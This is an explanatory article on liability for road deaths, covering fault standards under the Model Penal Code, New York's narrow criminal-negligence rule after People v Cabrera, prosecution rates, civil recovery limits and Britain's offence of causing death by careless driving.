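# Criminal and Civil Liability for Fatal Accidents, from Human Drivers to Automated Vehicles and AI Systems

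## Civil and criminal liability for a death

A person who kills someone by accident may be held liable in civil court, criminal court, or both. Civil liability is a duty to compensate the bereaved. Criminal liability is guilt of an offence that the state prosecutes and can punish, with prison if the offence is serious enough. The two differ in who brings the case, how strong the proof must be, and how much fault is required. The degree of fault decides most cases involving road deaths. Carelessness is enough for a civil claim, but a homicide conviction usually requires a more blameworthy state of mind (mens rea), which most drivers who kill by accident did not have.

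Courts developed these rules for people operating ordinary machines. Lawyers now apply them to deaths in which software was steering, or in which the person who died had been exchanging messages with a chatbot. In those cases, the human closest to the death may have done little to create the danger. An ordinary crash is easier to analyze, so this section starts there.

### One crash, two cases

In a hypothetical case, a sober, rested driver is travelling within the speed limit on a busy town street in the afternoon. He glances at a shop front for two seconds, fails to see a woman stepping onto a crossing, and kills her.

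Her family, or whoever administers her estate, can sue the driver for wrongful death. Statutes list who may claim (typically a spouse, children or parents) and the losses they may claim for, which include the income she would have brought home, funeral costs and, in many places, the loss of her company. If she lived for a while after the crash, a separate claim on behalf of the estate can cover her medical bills and suffering. The family has to show that the driver more likely than not failed to take the care a reasonable person would take, and that this failure caused her death. This standard of proof is called the balance of probabilities or, in American courts, a preponderance of the evidence. New Jersey Courts' *Reckless Vehicular Homicide* (2020), a model jury instruction, defines preponderance as the greater weight of credible evidence, which depends on how convincing the evidence is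 rather than on the number of witnesses.

The driver will probably pay little of this himself. Britain and nearly every American state require motorists to carry liability insurance. The insurer hires the lawyers, negotiates with the family and pays up to the limit of the policy, usually without a trial. British law requires unlimited cover for death and injury, but many American states require only tens of thousands of dollars of cover per person, far less than a jury might award for a death. A family that wants the rest has to claim it from the driver's own savings or house.

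A public prosecutor brings the criminal case. The family cannot start a state prosecution or settle one, and the prosecutor must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can bring prison, probation, a fine and a criminal record, all of which the driver bears personally. A driver can also receive a traffic ticket, which carries a small penalty, for an offence less serious than homicide, such as failing to yield. An acquittal does not end the family's civil claim, because evidence that leaves a jury with a reasonable doubt may still show that the claim is more likely true than not.

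For the glance at the shop front, the usual outcome is an insurance payment and perhaps a ticket.

### The ladder of mental states

The standard American account of criminal fault is the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. Its rules on culpability have been its most influential part, according to England's *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022). New Hampshire, for example, enacted them (New Hampshire General Court, *General Requirements of Culpability*). Section 2.02 defines four states of mind (UMKC School of Law, *Model Penal Code*), and sections 210.1 to 210.4 use them to define homicide offences (H2O, *Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*).

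| State of mind | The driver's attitude to the death | Homicide offence under the Code | Ordinary maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanted it | Murder | Life |
| Knowledge | Was practically certain it would follow | Murder | Life |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Manslaughter, or murder where the circumstances show extreme indifference to human life | Ten years, or life for murder |
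| Criminal negligence | Failed to perceive such a risk, in a gross departure from reasonable care | Negligent homicide | Five years |
| Ordinary negligence | Took less care than a reasonable person would | None (civil liability only) | None |
| Strict liability | Makes no difference | None | None |

A reckless driver is aware of a danger and continues anyway, while a criminally negligent driver fails to notice a danger they should have noticed. In both cases, the driver's conduct must depart grossly from that of a reasonable driver. If a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is enough for a conviction only when the legislature has said so. "Negligently" in the Code means criminal negligence, which is a much more serious fault than negligence in civil cases.

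Section 2.05 of the Code confines strict liability, which requires no fault, to "violations", minor offences that carry a fine but no prison. The drafters reasoned that nobody should suffer the condemnation of a criminal conviction without fault, but that a fine for a regulatory breach carries no such condemnation. Civil law applies strict liability more widely. If the woman on the crossing died because the car left the factory with defective brakes, her family could recover from the manufacturer under product liability without proving that anyone there was careless. Prosecuting the manufacturer is harder, partly because a company has no mind of its own, so a court must first decide whose state of mind counts.

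### Ordinary negligence as a sum

How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had readjusted her lines. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank. Her attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and was still away twenty-one hours later. Had he been aboard he could have found the leak and called for pumps. Judge Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether his absence was a failure of care by the barge's owner, and he reduced the question to three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L), and the burden of the precaution that would prevent it (B). Failing to take the precaution is negligent when

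B < P × L.

Hand put no figures on the barge, so this example uses invented ones for the driver's glance at the shop front. If the look was worth five cents to the driver, then B, the cost of keeping his eyes on the road, is $0.05. If a two-second glance on a street full of pedestrians has a one in a hundred million chance of killing someone, and the loss is $10 million, then P × L is $0.10. The precaution cost less than the harm it would have avoided on average, so the driver was negligent. On an empty country road, where the chance is one in ten billion, P × L falls to a tenth of a cent and the same glance is reasonable.

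Jurors do not do this arithmetic, and Hand offered the algebra tentatively. He ruled only that, in a crowded wartime harbour, it was fair to expect an attendant on board during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse for being away. The formula still shows how low the civil threshold is. A driver who omits a precaution is negligent if B is smaller than P × L by any amount, and almost every driver does this at least once a year.

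### Why criminal law adds "gross" and "unjustifiable"

In the barge case, negligence meant having to bear a share of a repair bill. If the same negligence were enough for homicide, two drivers could glance at the same shop window and only one would go to prison, because a pedestrian happened to be in his path. The word "gross" limits the offence to conduct that was plainly bad before anyone died. In Hand's terms (no court applies it as a ratio), the driver must have ignored a risk many times larger than whatever he gained by taking it. The word "unjustifiable" makes his reasons relevant. An ambulance driver with a dying patient may be justified in taking the substantial risk of going through a red light, but someone who takes the same risk for fun is not.

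A Texas case closely resembles the imagined crash. Robert Queeman's van hit the back of an SUV that had stopped, or nearly stopped, to turn left off a highway. The SUV rolled into the oncoming lane, where a truck struck it, and a passenger died. The jury acquitted Queeman of manslaughter, which requires recklessness, but convicted him of criminally negligent homicide, and the trial judge sentenced him to eighteen months. Writing for a unanimous Court of Criminal Appeals in *Robert Alan Queeman v. The State of Texas*, Judge Alcala (2017) agreed with a lower court that he should be acquitted. Queeman had been speeding, but the investigating trooper could not say by how much. He had been inattentive, but nobody had shown for how long or why. This evidence was enough to prove ordinary negligence but not gross negligence. The court also repeated the rule that jurors must judge how extreme a risk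 was from the conduct itself, not from the harm that followed.

Legislatures set the threshold for criminal liability, and they sometimes change it. California set three different thresholds in ten years, as Justice Richardson (1981) recounts in *People v. Watson*. From 1935, a driver who caused a death through ordinary negligence could be imprisoned for up to three years. In 1941 the legislature raised the requirement to reckless disregard, so prosecutors had to prove that the driver had actually been aware of the danger. Prosecutors later said that they won few convictions because this was so hard to prove, and the legislature repealed the statute in 1943. By 1945 the state had settled on gross negligence, which depends on what a reasonable person in the driver's position would have realised. California also still punishes deaths from ordinary negligence, as a lesser form of vehicular manslaughter,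 so the civil and criminal thresholds are sometimes the same.

### Changing the facts

A driver who kills someone after a short night's sleep probably faces only civil liability. If he had gone more than 24 hours without sleep, or fell asleep at the wheel, a New Jersey jury may infer that he was reckless. A sleeping driver does not choose to hit anyone, so his guilt rests on his earlier choice to keep driving. The first draft of the bill, New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning vehicular homicide and amending N.J.S.2C:11-5* (2003), would have made driving after 24 hours awake reckless by definition. Amendments weakened this to an inference that the evidence "shall" support, and then to one that it "may" support. A reckless killing of this kind is manslaughter under the Model Penal Code, while New Jersey has its own offence of reckless vehicular homicide.

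Using a phone while driving can support a finding of almost any of the lower levels of fault. In New Jersey, jurors may infer recklessness from unlawful use of a hand-held phone, though they are always free not to. Texas upheld a conviction for criminally negligent homicide, which requires less fault than recklessness. Jeri Montgomery had just ended a call when she realised that she had missed a motorway entrance, and she swerved towards it without signalling or looking, in front of a faster pickup truck. A man died in the pile-up. Judge Johnson (2012), in *Montgomery, Jeri Dawn*, found enough evidence for the conviction, but treated the lane change as the gross departure from ordinary care. The call was relevant because it helped to explain why she did not look. A driver who reads one message and drifts into a pedestrian is therefore a hard case, and a prosecutor would want evidence of more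 than phone use.

Gregory Andriotis made and took calls, downloaded Microsoft Excel and read spreadsheets while driving on a Florida interstate at least nine miles per hour over the limit of 70. He continued until seconds before he hit a family's stationary car, killing one child and seriously injuring the other three people in it. He had a clear view of about 1,900 feet, which gave him 14 to 16 seconds to react, but he never braked before the impact. Judge Soud (2025), in *Gregory Michael Andriotis v. State of Florida*, called the conduct wilful and wanton, Florida's test for reckless driving, and upheld convictions for vehicular homicide and for the three injuries, with sentences totalling 30 years. The case differs from Queeman partly in its evidence. Phone records and the car's event recorder showed how long Andriotis had been looking away and at what, which the Texas prosecutors could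 not show.

Drunk drivers usually have the awareness that recklessness requires, since almost everyone knows that alcohol impairs driving. If they kill someone, the offence under the Code is then manslaughter, and it can be murder if the facts are very bad. Robert Watson left a bar in Redding, California, ran a red light, skidded to a halt in the middle of a junction to avoid a car, and sped off again. Experts estimated that he was driving at 84 miles per hour in a 35 zone before he braked and hit a Toyota, killing a woman and her six-year-old daughter. Richardson held that prosecutors could charge second-degree murder based on "implied malice", which exists when a driver actually appreciates the danger to life and consciously disregards it. The near miss helped to show that Watson appreciated the danger. The ruling only let the charge go forward, and the majority said that it did not want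 murder charges to become routine. Chief Justice Bird, dissenting, thought the ruling would expose anyone who drives to a party, has a few drinks and kills someone on the way home to a murder charge. Drivers have since been convicted on this theory. The *People v. Carr* opinion, published by California Courts, describes the 2004 conviction of a drunk driver who ran three red lights with four children in his car, the last at 70 miles per hour. One of the children died.

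Racing can count as reckless even if the driver has not drunk alcohol. New York's highest court upheld a reckless manslaughter conviction against a driver who deliberately went 134 miles per hour in an area where he knew there was a sharp turn (New York Appellate Digest, *Recklessness Demonstrated In Operation of Vehicle*). His knowledge of the turn matters as much as the speed. The same court interprets criminal negligence narrowly, and many fatal crashes at lower speeds do not meet its standard.

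If the driver steers at the woman because he wants her dead, he acts with purpose, and the offence is murder. If he does not want to hurt anyone but drives through a packed crossing to escape the police, practically certain that he will kill somebody, he acts with knowledge, and the offence is also murder. The woman's family may recover less in a civil case if he meant to kill her than after the innocent glance, because American liability policies usually exclude harm that the driver intended.

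### Causation

For every grade of homicide, and in the civil case too, the conduct must have caused the death. The basic test is whether the victim would have died but for what the defendant did. That test alone would cover too much, since the woman would also be alive if the driver had never bought a car. The Code therefore also requires that the death be within the risk that made the conduct culpable. A death that happens in a different way can still count if it is the same kind of harm and is not too remote or accidental.

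Other people's acts often come between the conduct and the death, but most do not break the causal link. In Montgomery's crash, the pickup hit her car, her car hit a second truck, and that truck flipped and threw out the passenger who died, yet her lane change was still the cause. New Jersey Courts direct jurors that a driver whose crash made life support necessary is still responsible for the death after it is switched off, unless someone else's independent choice intervened. Civil courts can divide a loss among several causes. Hand let the *Anna C*'s owner recover a third of the sinking damages from each of two other companies, and the owner bore the remaining third. Criminal courts do not divide guilt this way when two drivers were careless.

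Someone who was not in the car is harder to hold liable. A New Jersey couple on a motorcycle each lost a leg when a texting driver hit them. The driver settled, and the couple sued the friend who had been texting him. The friend won because the evidence did not show that the friend knew or had reason to know he would read the message while driving, according to the summary in Iowa State University's *Kubert v. Best, et al*. The court also refused to hold phone companies liable for not designing a feature to block texts to drivers.

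### Levels of driving automation

When software shares the driving, the first question is whether a human was still supposed to be watching the road. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Levels 0 to 2, the human drives. A Level 2 system, called "driver assistance" from here on, both steers and controls speed, but the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) states that the person in the seat is driving even with their feet off the pedals and must supervise constantly. Someone who stops watching is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system does the whole task while it is engaged. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system prompts them to. At Level 4, which includes driverless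 taxis, safety does not depend on a person taking over, but the system works only in certain places or conditions. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere. The levels describe whichever feature is switched on, so one car can move between them in a single trip. They are also engineering terms, and *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to them, warns that "driving" may have a broader meaning in law.

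## Why most fatal crashes are not prosecuted as homicide: New York and the Cabrera ruling

New York's definition of criminal negligence follows the Model Penal Code almost word for word, but the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has applied it so narrowly that a sober driver can kill someone while driving far above the speed limit without committing any homicide offence. In the leading case, *People v Cabrera* (2008), four of the seven judges threw out the homicide convictions of a teenager who had killed three of his passengers.

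### The crash on Sackett Lake Road

One afternoon in June 2004, 17-year-old Brett Cabrera was driving four other teenagers to a lake in his parents' SUV. The speed limit was 55 miles per hour, and a sign before a downhill left-hand bend recommended 40. A police expert calculated from the marks the tyres made as the car began to spin that he entered the bend at 70 to 72. The SUV crossed to the wrong side of the road, went down an embankment and hit a utility pole and a tree. Three passengers died and the fourth was critically injured. Cabrera was sober. His junior licence allowed him no more than two passengers under 21 from outside his family and required him to make sure that everyone wore a seat belt, but none of his four passengers was wearing one.

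A jury convicted Cabrera of three counts of criminally negligent homicide, one count of assault, and reckless driving. The judge gave him the longest sentence available, one and a third to four years, and he had served it by the time the Court of Appeals ruled.

Judge Read, writing for the majority, held that a driver who fails to perceive a serious risk is criminally negligent only if he also created or increased that risk by doing something seriously blameworthy. Exceeding the speed limit does not usually qualify. In her words, "it takes some additional affirmative act" to turn speeding into "dangerous speeding". Under this rule, a boy who enters a 40 mph bend at 70 without realising that he might kill his friends is not criminally negligent, although the Code's definition, a gross failure to notice a serious risk, seems to describe him if taken literally.

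She relied on two cases the court had decided on the same day in 1990. In *People v. Boutin*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Involuntary Homicide Part 3*, a truck driver on a foggy, slushy motorway hit a police car that had stopped in his lane, with its emergency lights flashing, behind a broken-down tractor trailer. The crash killed both people in the police car. Nobody could explain why he had not seen the lights, though five other motorists who had passed the police car thought it was on the shoulder. The jurors told the judge three times that they could not agree before they convicted him. The Court of Appeals dismissed the case because the evidence showed only that he had failed to see the police car.

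In *People v. Paul V. S.* (1990), the New York Court of Appeals upheld the conviction of a driver who killed a state trooper. He was driving at least 90 mph in a 55 mph zone. He knew that the police were using radar there, he could see a line of stopped traffic ahead, and his passenger told him to slow down, but he sped up.

Cabrera's case is harder to accept than Boutin's, because Boutin was careless at most, while Cabrera alone created a risk by driving into a sharp bend at 70 mph. Read conceded that his driving was negligent and "unquestionably 'blameworthy'", but concluded that a 17-year-old who badly misjudges what he can manage on a difficult road is not blameworthy enough to be criminally negligent. She cited an earlier case in which a driver hit a pole at about 80 in a 55 zone on a dark country road, killing two passengers, and was not criminally negligent. The licence violations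 did not alter her conclusion, because seat belts would not have prevented the crash and the surviving passenger testified that the others had been talking among themselves and listening to music, not distracting Cabrera.

It is hard to say what extra act would have been enough without turning the offence into a different one. Read's example was "consciously accelerating in the presence of an obvious risk", but a driver who does that generally knows about the risk, which makes him reckless and guilty of a more serious offence, second-degree manslaughter. After *Cabrera*, a driver who does not notice the danger is guilty only if he was also doing something that most people would find outrageous, such as racing or driving drunk. (The same difficulty arises for people who design a risky machine and do not foresee the death.)

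Judge Graffeo, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the jury had heard evidence of such an act. Cabrera knew the road, crossed the centre line before the bend and never braked. A police expert said this was consistent with trying to "flatten" the curve, as racing drivers do. The prosecutor had told jurors in the opening statement that Cabrera saw a "NASCAR curve". Read answered that the prosecution had never accused him of a stunt, and quoted its closing argument that he "failed to perceive the great risk and harm he was creating". Appeal judges are supposed to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution. On that basis Graffeo had the better argument, because a reasonable jury could have concluded that Cabrera cut the corner on purpose. She added that some speeds may be so far above the limit that speeding alone should be enough. The majority left only the reckless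 driving conviction and the traffic infractions in place.

### The "rule of two"

New York prosecutors have reduced these rulings to an informal "rule of two", under which they need two traffic violations or careless acts to prove criminal negligence. The rule is not in any statute and probably goes back to *People v. Haney*, a 1972 decision about a man who drove through a red light on Staten Island at about 52 miles per hour and killed a woman who was crossing with the light in her favour. The court reinstated the homicide charge, which lower courts had dismissed, but said in a footnote that it was not deciding whether the speed or the red light alone would have been enough.

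Later judges tended to say that one fault was not enough for criminal negligence. In *People v Simmons*, New York State courts found no criminal negligence when a driver skidded through a stop sign and killed an infant. In 2008 Judge Read listed cases in which the evidence had been sufficient, and in nearly all of them the driver had been speeding while also racing, drunk or running a red light.

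Counting faults is only a rough guide, though. New York State courts also rejected a homicide charge against a driver who had allegedly drifted out of his lane and was doing 70 in a 65 mph zone when he hit a vehicle on the shoulder. Both faults were small, and judges look for conduct that a jury could call morally wrong. In a similar case, James McGrantham drove up an exit ramp in Brooklyn by mistake early one morning in 2006 and ended up on the wrong side of a parkway. He tried to escape by making a slow U-turn across three lanes, and a 20-year-old motorcyclist hit his door and died. In *People v McGrantham* (2009), the New York Court of Appeals dismissed the homicide count before trial but allowed a reckless driving charge to go ahead. The judges said the turn was "not wise" but not morally blameworthy enough for homicide.

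Lower courts have followed *Cabrera* closely. One driver took a highway exit ramp at 74 miles per hour, where the limit was 45, hit a tree and killed his passenger. According to New York Appellate Digest's *ALTHOUGH DEFENDANT WAS SPEEDING AT THE TIME HE LOST CONTROL* (2022), the appeals court vacated his convictions for homicide and reckless driving because he had done nothing wrong besides speeding and steering too late.

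The New York Appellate Division's *People v Munise* (2023) concerned a crash nearly identical to Robert Queeman's in Texas. A box truck hit the back of a car that was slowing to turn left and knocked it into oncoming traffic. Prosecutors argued that the truck driver had gone 10 to 18 seconds without braking. The court dismissed the case, holding that even if this were true, he had only failed to notice the car. Gregory Andriotis had a similar amount of time to react in Florida, but his phone records showed that he had been using his phone, while prosecutors in New York couldn't show what the truck driver had been doing.

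Most prosecutors never publish their reasons for not charging someone, but New York's attorney general does when a police officer or other peace officer causes a death, even off duty. These reports show how *Cabrera* works in practice. In December 2023, an off-duty policeman driving home through Long Island at 66 or 67 miles per hour in a 30 mph zone killed a man crossing the road. The officer was sober, had a green light and was apparently not using his phone. Newsday reported that the attorney general's investigators found nothing besides the speed that a court would call "morally blameworthy", so they brought no charge.

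Running a red light can change the outcome. Police say that the driver who killed a nurse on a Brooklyn crossing in August 2026 was doing 55 miles per hour, slower than the policeman, but that he went through a red light and fled. *Driver charged with killing Brooklyn nurse crossing Third Avenue* (Quigley and Khalifeh, 2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty to manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide, among other charges.

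### How often prosecutors bring charges

Nobody keeps a national count of prosecutions of drivers who kill pedestrians or cyclists. The US Department of Justice, the federal and state transportation departments and New York's criminal justice agency all told Newsday that they did not track them. KQED's *License to Kill* describes reporters travelling to courthouses across California to read paper files, because the state has no central court records. The existing figures come from journalists and campaigners, each covering one area for a few years at most.

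Newsday compared preliminary crash data for Long Island with the number of cases its two district attorneys said they had brought. The Star Tribune's *In crashes that kill pedestrians, the majority of drivers don't face charges* (2016) traced each pedestrian death in Minneapolis, St Paul and their suburbs through death certificates, police reports, news stories and court records. WHYY's *Philadelphia drivers rarely prosecuted for crashes that kill pedestrians, cyclists* reports an analysis by a local cycling group, which used a sample because the police lacked the resources to supply every case. The Center for Investigative Reporting read thousands of pages of police and court records from five counties around San Francisco, and Streetsblog SF's *On Bay Area News Stands* (2013) quotes its findings. Streetsblog NYC's *What Is A Life Worth In NYC?* covers the fewest crashes, ten from a single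 month in New York City, and draws on police releases, court filings and press reports.

| Area and period | Cases in the count | Drivers charged | Which charges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Island, 2019–20 | 135 pedestrians and cyclists killed | 20 (15%) | All but one case involved flight, drink or drugs | Newsday |
| New York City, January 2025 | 10 pedestrian deaths in which police identified the driver | 7 | Failure to yield, plus unlicensed driving in one case; no homicide charges | Streetsblog NYC |
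| Twin Cities, 2010–14 | 95 pedestrians killed | 28 (29%) | Mostly misdemeanours, including speeding | Star Tribune |
| Philadelphia, 2017–18 | A sample of 95 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists killed | 16% | Felonies only | WHYY |
| Bay Area, 2007–11 | 238 drivers at fault or suspected of a crime | About 40% | Any criminal charge | Streetsblog SF |

The percentages are not comparable because every count except the Bay Area's can include drivers who did nothing wrong, such as someone who could not have avoided a pedestrian who ran into the road. Newsday's data listed an error by the pedestrian or cyclist as a factor in 38% of the Long Island crashes, and conditions such as a slippery road in another 13%. Excluding those crashes leaves about 66 deaths, and the 20 prosecutions amount to about 30% of them. The Bay Area count covers only drivers who were at fault or under suspicion. If the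 same charges are divided by all 434 pedestrian deaths there, the rate falls to about 22%.

Missing information also lowers some of the rates. The Philadelphia group could not find out what had happened in 46% of its cases, so 16% is a minimum. Among cases with a known status, the rate is about 30%. In the Twin Cities, five hit-and-run drivers had never been found, so prosecutors could not charge them.

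In two years and 135 deaths, Long Island's prosecutors appear to have charged only one sober driver who stayed at the scene. In the Twin Cities, all nine drivers who received more than three months in custody had been drunk, had fled or had a medical condition that made it unsafe for them to drive. The three New York City drivers whose cases had finished paid fines of $250, $200 and $50, and two of them also did community service. In the Bay Area, 40% of convicted drivers spent no more than a day in jail.

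Homicide charges are rarer still. Fewer than 7% of drivers who cause fatal crashes in New York City face them, according to a 2015 report by the campaign group Transportation Alternatives, cited by Newsday. LAist found that Los Angeles police had booked 158 people for vehicular manslaughter in ten years, about one for every 13 road deaths. That ratio is crude because some of the dead were drivers who had caused their own crashes.

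Even drivers charged with manslaughter may not lose their licences for long. CalMatters obtained licensing records for 2,600 Californians charged with vehicular manslaughter since 2019, and about 1,000 of them had a valid licence.

### Why there are so few charges

The legal threshold explains much of New York's record. Maureen McCormick, a senior prosecutor in Nassau County, told Newsday that the courts were making it "harder and harder to bring charges", and few of the drivers prosecuted on Long Island were sober, as one would expect under *Cabrera*. But a lower threshold does not guarantee charges. In California, where ordinary negligence can be enough for a conviction, Bay Area prosecutors still left about 60% of the drivers in the count uncharged, though some of those cases may have been impossible to prove beyond reasonable doubt.

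In 2011 a teacher driving to a school killed a six-year-old girl on a crossing. Steve Wagstaffe, the district attorney of San Mateo County, agreed that the teacher was at fault but declined to prosecute because he thought jurors would sympathise with the driver, ABC7 News reported. He said in KALW's *Bay Area drivers face few consequences in pedestrian deaths* that jurors imagine themselves at the wheel and think "There but for the grace of God go I."

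New York's cases do not fit this explanation well. Juries convicted Cabrera, Boutin and the truck driver in *Munise*, and appellate judges overturned the convictions. Prosecutors choose which cases juries hear, so these three convictions do not show how jurors would decide the others. But Wagstaffe's view is also a prediction, and a prosecutor who acts on it never learns whether it was right.

Weak evidence is a more convincing reason, since the person best able to contradict the driver is usually dead. In December 2025 an off-duty policeman in a pickup truck killed a man crossing a dark road in Rockland County, New York. The officer thought he had been driving at 40 to 50 mph in a 40 mph zone. A calculation from the distance the body had travelled gave 52 to 63 mph, but that would be too high if the truck had carried the man part of the way. Security video did not show which lane either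 was in. The truck had no dashboard camera, and the officer refused to let investigators download its data recorder. Its windscreen was illegally tinted, letting through 28% of light when the state requires 70%. According to *AG declines charges in fatal Rockland crash involving off-duty NYPD officer* (2026), the attorney general decided that all this did not amount to criminally negligent homicide.

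Better evidence does not always lead to a charge. In August 2025 a police officer in a Queens park drove at about 7 miles per hour over a man who was apparently asleep in the road. Body cameras recorded it, and she was holding an open tube of lip gloss in one hand and the applicator in the other. Streetsblog NYC's *AG James Won’t Charge Cop Who Ran Over And Dragged Sleeping Man* (2026) reports that investigators saw no sign that holding them had stopped her from steering, and the attorney general did not charge her. Peter Beadle, a lawyer and road safety campaigner, said there was a strong case that she had been negligent. There probably was a strong case for civil negligence, but homicide has a different test.

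Prosecutors and police also make little use of lesser charges. New York City has its own offence of injuring a pedestrian by failing to yield, which carries up to 30 days in jail. It does not require criminal negligence, so *Cabrera* cannot explain why it is rarely used. Streetsblog NYC found that it was the most serious charge in only 33 crashes in 2023, and that two drivers received the 30-day sentence.

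Campaigners see a bias towards motorists. Daniel Flanzig, a lawyer who represents crash victims, told Newsday that people call crashes "accidents" and assume that nobody was at fault, when someone could probably have prevented the death. Bias is difficult to prove, because a prosecutor with no sympathy for drivers will also decline to charge homicide if they expect to lose on appeal.

One New York case gives the campaigners some support. In 2010 a county judge upheld a hunter's conviction for criminally negligent homicide. The hunter had fired into thick brush, in fog and rain, at what he took to be the back of a deer's head, and had killed a member of his own party. Like Cabrera, he did not expect to kill a friend, and the judge cited *Cabrera* in deciding that the jury could find him guilty. Firing without knowing what is behind the target is arguably a more deliberate act than misjudging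 a bend, but Cabrera also chose his speed. Judges may find his mistake easier to forgive because they drive every day and seldom hunt.

### The case for restraint and the reform bills

Defence lawyers oppose a lower threshold because it would make so many more people criminally liable. William Kephart, who has defended drivers in a dozen fatal cases on Long Island, told Newsday that he feared making a criminal of "an everyday person who has a lapse of judgment". Scott Newman, a Minnesota state senator, took the same view of a proposal to increase the penalty for careless driving that causes serious injury. If ordinary negligence were a crime, he told the Star Tribune, "all of us would be criminals." This is a good argument against prosecuting a driver who glances at a shop front, but a poor one against prosecuting a driver doing 66 in a 30 zone, because most people don't speed by that much.

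Reformers in New York want an offence between a traffic ticket and criminally negligent homicide. The New York State Senate's bill, the *vehicular violence accountability act* (2025), would create the misdemeanour of "death by vehicle". A driver would be guilty if he failed to take ordinary care and committed a traffic infraction that caused the death. One infraction would be enough, so the rule of two would no longer matter. The offence would become a felony of the same class as criminally negligent homicide in some circumstances, such as when the driver was at least 20 miles per hour over the limit, committed more than one infraction or killed more than one person.

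Under this bill, Cabrera would probably have been guilty of the felony, because he was speeding and killed three people. The off-duty policeman on Long Island would probably have been guilty of it too. McGrantham could have been guilty of the misdemeanour for the U-turn.

The bill would also cover much milder conduct. Its list of infractions includes failing to take due care to avoid a pedestrian. When the victim was on foot, the same lack of care could therefore satisfy both elements of the offence, and ordinary negligence would be a crime. BK Reader's *No Charges For Off-Duty DSNY Officer in Fatal Brooklyn Crash* describes a sober driver who turned left on a green light at about 10 miles per hour and killed a woman crossing with a "walk" signal. The attorney general found no evidence of gross negligence. The bill would expose that driver to almost a year in jail, the result Kephart fears,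 although Britain accepted something similar when it made causing death by careless driving an offence.

The legislature has been slow to act. FastDemocracy's *S 2114* (2025) shows that the bill cleared the Senate's transportation committee in May 2025 and was back there in January 2026. Senators have been more willing to increase punishment for the worst drivers. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 4774* (2025) records that in June 2025 they passed a bill creating a felony of vehicular homicide and sent it to the Assembly. But the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S4774A* (2025) limits that offence to drivers who act with "depraved indifference to human life". A prosecutor who cannot prove criminal negligence could not prove depraved indifference either, so the bill would not affect cases like Cabrera's.

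### What the family can recover

Read herself described Cabrera's driving as negligent, so his passengers' families would probably have won a civil claim against him. New York law makes a vehicle's owner liable for the negligence of anyone who drives it with permission, so the families could also have sued his parents.

Collecting the money is harder because New York requires drivers to carry only $50,000 of liability insurance for one death and $100,000 for two or more deaths in one crash. If Cabrera's parents had bought the minimum, the three families would have had to share $100,000. California raised its minimum to $30,000 per person in 2025, and Pennsylvania's is $15,000. Many drivers buy more than the minimum, but those with few assets to protect have little reason to.

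Suppose a jury awards $1 million against a New York driver who has the minimum required insurance, no savings and a salary of $50,000. The insurer pays $50,000. State law lets the family take up to 10% of his gross pay, or $5,000 a year. The unpaid $950,000 accrues 9% interest, or $85,500 a year, so his payments will never reduce the debt. He can also file for bankruptcy, which under federal law can wipe out a debt for a death he caused through ordinary negligence, but not if he was drunk or caused the harm wilfully and maliciously. Families' lawyers therefore commonly settle for the policy limit.

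The victim's household may have underinsured-motorist coverage, which can pay some of what the driver's insurance does not. Otherwise, the family needs a defendant with more money. If the driver was working, his employer is usually liable too, and federal rules require most interstate trucking companies to carry at least $750,000 of coverage. Families with identical losses can therefore receive very different amounts depending on whether the driver was in his own car or a company truck.

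## A lower threshold: Britain's offence of causing death by careless driving

Causing death by careless driving has been an offence in Britain since 18 August 2008, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The driving need be no worse than would make the driver liable in a civil claim, so a driver who glances at a shop front and kills a pedestrian on a crossing can go to prison. Opponents feared that the offence would put people in prison for a moment's inattention, while campaigners for crash victims worried that prosecutors would use it for drivers who deserved a more serious charge.

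Before 2008, a driver who killed someone through fault that fell short of dangerous driving faced only a charge of careless driving, the same charge he might face for reversing into a tree. The court did not hear about the death, and he could plead guilty by post. *Causing Death by Careless driving* (2018), a ten-year review of the offence by RoadPeace, a charity for crash victims, describes the case that led to the charity's founding. In October 1990 a van driver ran a red light and killed Mansoor Chaudhry, a 26-year-old motorcyclist. The driver received a small fine and three penalty points. The 2008 offence allowed courts to punish such drivers for the death, although their driving was already a crime.

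### "Below" and "far below"

The Road Traffic Act, as quoted in Cycling UK's *Prosecutors and the courts* (2017), defines careless driving as driving that "falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". Driving is dangerous if it falls "far below" that standard and the danger of injury or serious damage to property would be obvious to a competent and careful driver. Parliament later chose a similar imaginary driver as the safety benchmark for self-driving vehicles. The table lists the main offences in England and Wales, with the current maximum sentences for dangerous and careless driving taken from Beard's *Sentencing for causing death by dangerous or careless driving* (2026).

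| Offence | Fault required | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence manslaughter | A breach of duty that carried a serious and obvious risk of death, and that a jury considers bad enough to be criminal | Life |
| Causing death by dangerous driving | Driving far below the standard, with obvious danger | Life |
| Causing death by careless driving | Driving below the standard | Five years |
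| Careless driving | Driving below the standard, whether or not anyone is hurt | None (fine and penalty points) |

Prosecutors seldom charge drivers with manslaughter. Parliament created the offence of causing death by dangerous driving in 1956, largely because jurors were reluctant to convict motorists of manslaughter.

The tests for careless and dangerous driving both concern the driving, not the driver's state of mind. Cycling UK notes that Parliament removed mens rea from the more serious offence in 1991, when it replaced "reckless" driving with "dangerous" driving. The prosecutors' guidance includes a case in which a driver pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, and his mistake was no defence. A driver's knowledge can count against him, for example if he knew his brakes were failing, but he cannot escape conviction by showing that he never noticed the danger.

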